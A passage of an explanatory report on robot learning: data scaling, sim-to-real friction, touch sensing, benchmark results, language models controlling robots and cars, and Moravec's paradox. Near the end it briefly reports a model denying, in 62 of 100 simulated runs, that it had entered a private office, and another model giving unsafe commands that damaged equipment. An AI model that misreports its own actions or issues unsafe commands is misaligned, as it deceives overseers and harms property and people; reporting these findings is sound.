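Going by its own figures, Generalist's data collection has grown more slowly than that so far. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gave a total of 270,000 hours in November 2025, with 10,000 more added each week. Tenfold yearly growth would have brought the total to about 700,000 hours by April, but the actual total fits a steady rate of about 11,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, closing the gap would take almost 1,700 years, so how soon it closes depends almost entirely on whether collection speeds up.

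The 57 years are also a different kind of data from Goldberg's one year. He counted video paired with a robot's motor commands, while Generalist recorded people wearing inexpensive devices as they worked. Generalist used no robot data to pretrain GEN-1. The devices capture movement directly, which makes the recordings much more useful than ordinary video. But the recordings don't show which commands would make a particular robot's arm move the same way, so GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data for each new task.

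This data can replace much of the robot data, though the two are not equivalent hour for hour. On a set of simple tasks, Generalist's earlier model GEN-0 succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 19% for a version without pretraining. GEN-1 reached 99%, but only part of that further gain came from more data, because its training methods were also better.

Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. Robots may need less data than language models because one factory job uses a narrow range of movements, or they may need more, as Goldberg expects, because physical skill is more complex than text. GEN-0's developers found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the number of hours, and a single total doesn't measure either.

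### Contact forces and simulation

A simulator could in principle supply unlimited practice. Training in simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but policies that handle simulated objects successfully often fail with real ones. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap.

Friction shows why the gap is so large for grasping. Two fingers hold up a glass of weight *W* only if each presses with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*), where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. If a glass of water weighs, say, 4 newtons, each finger must press with 4 newtons when *μ* is 0.5, but with 8 when the glass is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25. A policy that learned in simulation to press with 5 newtons would drop the wet glass, and one that always pressed much harder might break a thin one.

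Friction depends on microscopic features of both surfaces, and soft materials change shape under pressure. According to Goldberg, these effects are extremely hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. A simulation can look realistic even when its forces are wrong.

One recent result suggests a way around part of the problem. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (Generalist, August 2026) describes a model that can watch a demonstration recorded in a simulator and then do the same task with a real robot, even though its pretraining included no simulated data. The model apparently gets the task from the demonstration and its knowledge of real contact from recordings of people. So far this works only for some simple tasks.

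### Hands and touch

People can hold a glass without calculating friction because they feel it begin to slip and tighten their grip. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some robot hands match individual features. One can move in 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability of a human hand, and the tiny sensors don't yet survive heavy use.

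Robots have handled objects without a sense of touch more often than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks said he had "wildly underestimated" robots with only cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter by sight, after operators had demonstrated each task hundreds of times. The designer had thought both tasks would require a sense of force.

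But these robots were unreliable. Rivière and Denain put their average success rate across the challenge at about 52%, and the robot with the key took about five times as long as a person. It also positioned the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Cameras may be enough for a demonstration, but touch could still matter for reliability, particularly when the gripper blocks the cameras' view of the object.

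The lack of touch also affects the training data. An operator who can't feel what the robot is holding tends to move slowly and cautiously, and a policy that copies those movements will be slow too. Generalist gives this as one reason for recording people working with their own hands.

### Slow trials

Reinforcement learning, which helped language models so much in mathematics, is much slower and more expensive with robots. A proof checker can reject hundreds of bad proofs in the time a robot takes to reach for a cup. If each attempt at a task takes five minutes and a person needs another minute to put everything back, one robot needs 50 hours for 500 attempts. Broken objects and worn parts add to the cost.

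Simulated trials are cheaper but slow, because the computer has to calculate every contact. In the system that Larchenko and colleagues used, each simulated home ran at less than a fifth of real speed, so they needed to run six at once on one graphics processor to gain experience slightly faster than real time. Testing one version of their policy ten times on each of 100 tasks took eight machines about 20 hours and cost about $300.

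Researchers can run fewer trials if they compare robot policies in pairs, as in a chess tournament. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this approach and cites RoboArena, a shared service for testing policies, as an example. A ranking shows which policy is best but not how often it fails, which a buyer also needs to know.

### Weak transfer, and what robots could do in early 2026

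With enough demonstrations, a robot can become good at one task in one place. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main obstacle to wider use. A factory can keep the same bins and lighting for years, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture, and they don't want to retrain a robot each time.

Variety in the training data seems to help. When Physical Intelligence trained its earlier model π0.5 without recordings from robots placed in many other homes, it followed instructions about familiar kinds of object 66% of the time, down from 86%. Removing web images and text made no difference in that test, though they may help more with unfamiliar objects.

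In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks. For each task they considered the best robot of any shape, excluding remote-controlled robots. The table gives their ratings.

| Stage | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | None |
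| Validated in the lab | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | None | Manoeuvre underwater |

Picking varied items in a warehouse is the only handling task that has reached commercial production. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such systems above 99%. No household task has moved beyond the lab, although robots can do parts of several. One could load plates but not forks into a dishwasher, and another could carry a trash bag outside but not tie it.

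A job such as folding laundry is much easier for a robot when the objects are alike. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. A household robot would have to fold all of these items.

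### Why one robot benchmark gives 89% and another 12%

Stanford HAI's success rates, given earlier, were 89.4% on RLBench and 12% on household tasks. The household figure, 12.4% before rounding, comes from a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K. The gap between the two rates does not by itself show that robots succeed in simulation and fail in real homes. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, writes that humanoid robots still fail about 88% of household tasks.

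But BEHAVIOR-1K also runs in simulation. *BEHAVIOR-1K (2024)*, the paper that introduced it, describes a simulator called OmniGibson. The organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest based on the benchmark, describe its settings as "virtual home environments". People do chores like these in real life, but no physical robot attempted them. The simulated robot has two arms and, instead of legs, a base that rolls in any direction.

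The difference between 89.4% and 12.4% therefore can't measure the sim-to-real gap. A more likely explanation is that RLBench mostly tests short actions with one arm, such as opening a drawer, whereas a BEHAVIOR chore can involve finding several objects, carrying them between rooms and using an appliance. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would complete 19 steps in a row about 12% of the time.

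The 12.4% is also out of date. Larchenko and colleagues fully completed 27.3% of attempts in the 2026 contest and finished only ninth. They used a general language model to control the robot on some tasks. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the new contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and allowed less time for each. On the 50 older tasks, the partial score (the average share of a chore's goals met) of the team's VLA alone rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year.

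Partial scores can make a robot look more useful than it is. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence (2026)* reports that, in the same contest, a system scored 0.464 for clearing up a desk without completing the job once in ten attempts. Results also vary greatly between chores. The second-placed entry, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K (2026)*, made microwave popcorn in at least 90% of attempts but never managed to make a pizza.

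None of these figures measures how often robots fail in real homes. A policy trained in the simulator would probably do worse in a real kitchen, because simulated contact is inaccurate. Companies that train robots on real data for a few chores can do much better on those chores.

### Results from newer robot models

The models released since Epoch AI's assessment have improved in both reliability and transfer, though seldom in the same test. Generalist published some of the longest runs of repeated work for GEN-1. If a robot completes *n* attempts in a row without failing, and the attempts are independent, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). The table applies this bound to five of the runs.

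| GEN-1 task | Successes in a row | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 97.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.8% |

Establishing a 99% success rate takes about 300 successes in a row, so only the run with blocks is long enough to do it by itself. The evidence is weaker if Generalist chose its best runs to publish. Even so, these runs are much longer than those in a typical demonstration video. Generalist also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and some jobs would need higher rates.

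GEN-1.5 is less reliable but learns faster. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and very little extra training, the average rose to 83%. These rates are too low for most jobs, but earlier robots needed hours of data to learn a new task.

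π0.7 offers evidence of another kind of transfer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although nobody had ever recorded those arms folding laundry. It succeeded about as often as expert operators who were using the arms for this job for the first time, after an average of 375 hours of practice on other robots. It was less successful when asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. It did part of the job after a few false starts, and performed much better when a person talked it through each step.

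In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada calls the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Developers tested it on more than 200 tasks. *Google Unveils Its Strongest Robot VLA* (Zhidx, 2026), a Chinese report, gives results for three of them. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, which still failed about half the time.

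The model's best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. Phoenix's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. At a 96% success rate, someone would have to correct one placement in 25, which may be acceptable in a trial but could delay a busy production line.

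### Is more data enough?

Goldberg said in an interview with UC Berkeley News, republished in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that roboticists had split into two camps. One expects that large models trained on enough data will produce general-purpose robots. The other, which he thought was still the majority, relies on physics, mathematics and explicit models of the robot's surroundings.

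Generalist has some of the best evidence for the first camp. In GEN-0, the error in predicting the next movement fell steadily as the pretraining data grew, following the formula

*L* = (*D*_c/*D*)^*α*

where *D* is the amount of data, and *D*_c and *α* are constants that depend on the task. Each tenfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by the same proportion. If *α* were 0.2, for example, the cut would be 37%. Language models improved in a similar way, and larger models became useful for work that smaller ones could not do. But the formula predicts errors in movement, not the share of tasks completed. A small error in position may not matter when folding a towel, while the same error makes a key miss its lock. The formula also cannot guarantee that progress will continue beyond the amounts of data already tested.

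Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually work best, but he disagrees about how to get the data. He wants engineers to combine learned models with older methods, such as calculating a safe path for the arm, so that robots become reliable enough to sell. The robots would then collect data while they worked, and their makers could use it to teach them related tasks.

Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has done this with machines that sort packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data.

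This and the warehouse robots in Epoch AI's assessment support his claim that engineering can get robots into paid work. Ambi's record is weaker evidence that working robots will close the data gap. Its machines collected about five and a half years of data per year, while Generalist collects about 59 years' worth at 10,000 hours a week. Packages also provide much less variety than the homes, bakeries and factories in Generalist's recordings. But Ambi's machines record what a real robot did and whether it succeeded, and customers pay for the sorting. A company that pays people to wear recording devices needs other funding until its robots are good enough to sell.

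Other researchers doubt the approach itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that robots need a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action before the robot takes it. A child can learn that a cup pushed off a table will fall without seeing thousands of demonstrations. In LeCun's preferred design, the model predicts the important features of a scene and ignores details such as the exact reflections on a glass.

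Meta tested this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot data. Robots using the model picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in new labs with success rates of 65% to 80%. The result suggests that video can replace a lot of robot data in simple tasks, but it doesn't show that the method can handle laundry or keys. The approaches also overlap, since π0.7 uses a small world model to generate images of how the scene should look after the next step.

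The work of Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, suggests a different objection. Hurst built two-legged robots with springs in their legs, so that their bodies absorbed impacts and did some of the balancing. If hands need the same kind of design, a larger collection of movements won't be enough, because a stiff gripper with little sense of touch can't respond to a slipping glass as a soft fingertip does. The robots that turned keys using only cameras show that better training can partly make up for simple hardware. They succeeded about half the time, and it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement will require better hands.

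## Do gains in language models carry over to robots and cars?

Robot makers are short of data, and knowledge from text and images can partly make up for the shortage. Recent language models have made robots much better at working out what an instruction means and which object it refers to. They have helped less with precise or fast movement, and the largest models are too slow to steer a car.

### Three routes from a language model to a robot

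Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) start as general models that developers train further on robot data, as Physical Intelligence did with Google's Gemma 3. VLAs tend to do worse on tasks and in places unlike those in their robot data, as *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out.

Other developers separate planning from movement. A language model decides what to do next, such as moving the cup before the plate, and a VLA or other learned policy moves the arm. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired GPT-6 Astra with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in this way. GPT-6 Astra could correct the choice of object and bring the gripper into a good position before π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of simulated tasks.

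In direct control, a general model controls the robot without a learned robot policy. The model receives camera images and either chooses each movement or writes a program that does so, and conventional software converts the result into motor commands. Direct control is the clearest test of whether gains carry over, because researchers can change the language model and keep everything else the same.

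### Picking up scissors by direct control

RoboDojo is a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot has to find the object named in the instruction, such as a pair of scissors, among several on a table and lift it at least 10 cm. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra does this.

At each turn the model receives three images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the positions of both grippers. It replies with a target, which might be to move the right gripper, open and pointing down, to a spot 15 cm above the scissors. Conventional software checks that the arm can get there, plans a path and carries out the movement. The next message contains new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, say 20 mm. The model can then correct the position, lower the gripper,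 close it and lift. If the gripper comes up empty, the new images show this and the model can try again, within a limit of 100 turns.

The model corrected for some surprisingly large disturbances. Zhang and colleagues took eight arrangements of objects that it could already handle and reversed the direction of the robot's coordinates without explaining the change. The model still succeeded in four. In one run it wrote that it had confused forward with back. When they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm, it succeeded in three.

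Judging distance from ordinary images is hard, so Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, also gave the model estimates of depth and let it calculate positions with code. The standard calculation for a camera is

*x* = *Z*(*u* − *u*₀)/*f*

where *Z* is the object's depth, *u* − *u*₀ is its distance in pixels from the centre of the image, and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the scissors are 0.8 metres away and appear 60 pixels right of centre, and *f* is 600, they lie 0.8 × 60/600 = 0.08 metres, or 8 cm, to the right. Depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts, although the estimated depths could be wrong by tens of centimetres. The model could presumably fix some of the remaining error by looking again as the gripper approached.

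Turn-by-turn control is slow. In the Galbot Team's test of a simulated humanoid, 30 seconds of walking or running took 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation had to pause for almost three hours in total to wait for the model's responses.

A program written in advance avoids this delay. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write one that played a simulated piano by sending commands to 45 joints every twentieth of a second. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a similar approach with real robot arms. Claude helped develop programs for eight tasks, and the robot ran each program 30 times without calling the model and succeeded in 92% of trials. That is a strong result for those eight tasks, but a finished program can handle only the situations its code covers.

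### What changed on RoboDojo

On 4 August 2026, the best robot policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks succeeded 14.9% of the time, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached 22.5% by controlling the robots directly, ahead of all 40 public robot policies. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 0.9% with the same control software, so nearly all of the improvement between the two models came from the language model.

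The table compares the success rates of GPT-6 Astra and DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies by then.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New objects and surroundings | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra gained its lead on the tasks that depend most on understanding. It arranged blocks to solve equations in 40% of attempts, while no robot policy succeeded. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. The comparison slightly favours GPT-6 Astra because it received a written description of each task and the robot policies did not.

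Some of the model's weakness came from the software around it. Wang and colleagues kept the same model but let it see all the earlier images from an attempt, and stopped each movement after 0.8 seconds so that it could look again. They also gave it the depth estimates, better gripper readings and code for calculating positions, and removed the limit on turns. Together, these changes raised its score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 50.3. It then completed 43% of attempts in a sample covering all 42 tasks, and its precision score rose above DM0.5's. Making the model reason for longer did not help. It scored 38.0 at medium effort and 37.4 at high effort.

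These results make it harder to judge how quickly the models themselves are improving. If two robot systems use different language models and different control software, either difference could explain why one scores higher.

Tests on real robots have gone less well. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. In another small trial, described in *VICTR* (2026), the model wrote its own program for controlling a real robot, including safety stops. It planned well, but policies trained for the robot still carried out the movements better.

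Good behaviour in text also carries over poorly to robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 control a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, the model denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

The Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. Its publisher, Playground, sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in them. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

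A rating reflects how reliably a system outscores others on the same benchmark, much as a chess rating reflects wins against other players. If one system is rated *d* points higher than another, its odds of getting the higher score are 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051, about 800 points above π0, which led the index in October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 are therefore about 100 to 1.

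For two years, the leading system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasts a year, the odds will multiply by more than 1,300, compared with about 5 at the earlier pace.

There is little evidence yet that the faster trend will last. It covers less than three months, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days of each other. Models built for robots have stayed on the slower trend. Odds of 100 to 1 also don't mean that one system is 100 times as capable as another. If one system completed 22% of tasks on every benchmark and another completed 20%, the first would win on every benchmark, and its odds would be very high despite the small difference.

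The share of tasks that systems can do reliably is easier to interpret. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. A year ago, the leading system could do 17% of their tasks at least 80% of the time. That share reached 25% by August 2026 and 43% three months later.

Results on real robots are much lower. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses physical robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, figures that appear to include the failed attempts. An employer would also need someone to clear up after the nine failures. Playground projects that the figures would fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if the model succeeded nine times in ten, "purely by failing less". This implies that each attempt now takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50.

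Playground forecasts that the model's success rate will reach 90% within a year if the recent pace of improvement continues, but only about 25% at the older pace. Going from 10% to 90% would raise the odds of success 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.

Other new tests also show large gaps. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid trial, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. According to the Chinese report *Both Score Zero at Physical Manipulation* (Sina, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects in Robots' Last Exam, a set of ten workplace scenarios that includes making milk tea and coffee.

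### General ability or training on robots?

Language models that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots. Across 21 models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. These models control robots through code, so the result fits the idea that general progress carries over.

The newest leaders in the robot ratings do much better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend set by earlier models, equivalent to nine times the odds of success, and Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. General intelligence scores don't explain the excess either. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by 7 points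 and the robot rating by 317.

Playground believes that AI companies are now training their general models specifically to use robots, though it accepts that its public results can't establish the cause. Such training is possible. The Decoder describes a study from early 2026 that improved the robot code language models write by using reinforcement learning with rewards from physics simulations. A simulator can check whether a cube has left the table, just as a test can check whether a program works.

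Another explanation is that the models learned about space from other work. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) connects GPT-6 Astra's skill with its ability to build three-dimensional models of objects such as a car's transmission. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9% on a computer-aided design test, up from 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 92.7% on a test of finding the right place on a screen, up from 76.9%. Both skills could help a model place a gripper, and coding and general intelligence scores do not measure either skill well.

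OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions training for computer use and professional work but not for robots. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on robotics either. This is weak evidence, because companies leave a lot out of such announcements.

The two explanations may apply to different models. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.5 came with a general improvement in spatial skills. The jump from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 is harder to explain that way, because coding improved only slightly while robot control improved a lot. Robot training seems a more likely explanation, but only OpenAI can confirm it. If general training produced the gains, further progress in language models should bring more of them automatically. If companies trained the models to control robots, future gains depend on how much of that training they do and how well simulated practice prepares a model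 for real objects.

One way to tell whether the gains are narrow would be to test the models with unfamiliar robots on tasks that no developer could have practised. Narrow gains could explain the low scores for handling objects in Robots' Last Exam, but the tasks may also be too hard for any current model.

### What pretraining adds when other things are equal

Researchers can answer this question more directly for VLAs, because they can train the same design with and without a general model as its starting point. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, an early VLA. A version with 5 billion parameters, trained only on robot data, succeeded 9% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The same network succeeded 42% of the time when it started from a model pretrained on images and text. A version 11 times larger, which kept training on web data while it learned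 to move the robot, reached 63%.

This is consistent with the later finding that π0.5 did just as well in one test when Physical Intelligence removed web images and text from the robot training. The model still started from a network that had learned from images and text, so it may already have had most of the benefit.

The Toyota Research Institute tested a different kind of pretraining in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It trained general robot policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, adapted them to particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained on only one task. Its staff ran 1,800 trials on real robots without knowing which policy they were testing. They also ran more than 47,000 trials in simulation.

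After adapting to a task, the pretrained policies usually did better, especially when conditions differed from those in training. They needed a third to a fifth as many demonstrations to learn a new task. Without that adaptation, their advantage was much less consistent. Toyota's pretraining data came from robots, so its experiment shows that training on one physical task helps with another. Unlike the RT-2 comparison, it doesn't measure how much robots gain from training on text.

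General models and specialised ones still have different strengths. Wallstreetcn's *Upset at RoboColiseum*, another Chinese report, describes a simulated contest in which four leading language models beat specialised robot policies on instruction following and spatial understanding. All four lost to the specialised policy Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. It could follow that advice at once, so it had the necessary control but didn't use information it presumably had about pots.

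### General models in cars

Driving companies use general models mainly to interpret scenes. Waymo's research system EMMA, described in 2024, was a version of Google's Gemini that received camera images and wrote the car's planned path as text. Its plans improved by 6.7% when it first described the important objects and reasoned about them. But EMMA needed a lot of computing power, could process only a few images at a time and could not use lidar or radar, so it was not ready to replace the software in Waymo's taxis.

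In December 2025 Waymo described a design in which one part combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar and reacts quickly, while another interprets unusual scenes. Waymo made the second part by training Gemini further on driving data. If a vehicle is burning ahead, for example, the sensors may detect enough room to pass, but the Gemini-based part can recognise that the car should go another way. Gemini has learned about fires from text and pictures, so Waymo's cars don't have to encounter many burning vehicles first. Progress in language models can therefore help directly with the rare-event problem.

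Cars need much faster responses from a model than robot arms do. At 30 miles an hour, a car would travel more than 500 metres during one of the 40-second calls to GPT-6 Astra in the Galbot Team's test. Smaller models trained for driving can respond in time. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Alpamayo-R1, which produces a written explanation of its decision and a planned path within 99 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 1.3 metres. In difficult situations it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path.

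These tests measure planned paths, so we can't infer from them how many crashes a better plan would prevent. Waymo's crash figures cover its whole system, including the maps, sensors and remote staff, so we can't use them to isolate a language model's contribution either.

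## Is there a rule that predicts which domain comes next?

The best-known candidate, Moravec's paradox, has a mixed record. It holds that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, which implies that machines will do scientific research before they fold clothes. Simpler rules, based on the data available for a task and how easily its results can be checked, fit the past better.

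### Moravec's claim and his explanation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He estimated that by 1991 an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

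Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors needed to see and move to survive, so natural selection kept improving the parts of the brain that control these abilities. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Nearly everyone sees and walks well, so we don't notice how difficult these skills are, whereas reasoning feels difficult because we aren't very good at it.

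### Erdil's version

Age can't be the whole explanation, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raises this objection in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) and offers a fuller explanation, starting with the size of the human genome.

The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so holds 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low, but the error hardly matters, because the connections would still need more than 130,000 times as much space as the genome has.

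The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. It has room only for a general layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person's experience has to determine the rest. Erdil compares evolution to designing a neural network and its training procedure, and a person's life to the training itself. Moravec (1998) made a similar point earlier in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, noting that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the links of all its 100,000 neurons, but that people have 100 billion neurons and a genome of only a few billion bits.

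Erdil then estimates how much computing this lifelong training takes. Each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second, so the brain performs roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to:

(10^14 to 10^16) × 10^9 = 10^23 to 10^25 operations

Moravec used a different method and arrived at the low end of the range for the brain's speed. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

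Meta used about 4 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3 on far more text than any person could read. Erdil argues that if the brain learned no more efficiently than such a network, today's AI would already be superhuman. The brain must therefore have better ways of learning at least some skills.

Robotics offers a rough check on this argument. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours. Generalist trained GEN-1 on more than four times as many hours of physical activity, and the model still can't do most of what a 20-year-old can do with their hands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a person has better hands and a sense of touch.

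Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in skills that are both old and valuable for survival, such as seeing and moving. Communication is old, but being good at it was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. Machines should therefore catch up sooner where evolution has improved skills little, and where they can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

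Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution has shaped a skill, so Erdil suggests using the gap between ordinary and excellent people with the same amount of training as a proxy. Strong selection tends to leave little variation. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. The larger the gap, the earlier machines should take over the task. This would also explain why the paradox is surprising, since people tend to call a task hard when the best performers are much better at it than they are.

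Object recognition is a poor fit for the proxy. Almost everyone can name the objects in a photograph, so people differ very little in this skill, and machines should have been slow to learn it. But they caught up with people in about 2015, a decade before they began proving major theorems. Erdil calls the proxy only one signal among many, and could attribute the early success to the unusual amount of data in ImageNet. But a rule that combines evolution and data without specifying the weight of each can fit almost any order of progress in hindsight.

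### Did researchers look at a fair sample of tasks?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. AI researchers instead pay attention to tasks that are easy for only one of the two. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, because there is nothing left to discover. They also spend little time on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

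To see how this could produce the paradox, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and researchers study all those on which people and machines differ but only one in 20 of the others.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Tasks researchers study |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people and machines | 400 | 20 |
| Hard for people and machines | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |

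Among all 1,000 tasks, 80% of those that are easy for people are also easy for machines, compared with only 20% of those that are hard for people. The correlation is +0.6, so difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for machines. Among the tasks that researchers study, the shares are 17% and 83%, and the correlation is −0.67. It would be −1 if researchers completely ignored the tasks that are easy for both people and machines and those that are hard for both. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the example shows only that the paradox could arise this way.

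Two recent studies come closer to a test, though neither set out to test a fair sample of tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models the tedious tasks that economists use in experiments to make people work. The models averaged 100% on addition, which people find demanding, and did badly at counting zeros, which people find easier. Those results fit the paradox, but the models also struggled with Sudoku, which people find hard too.

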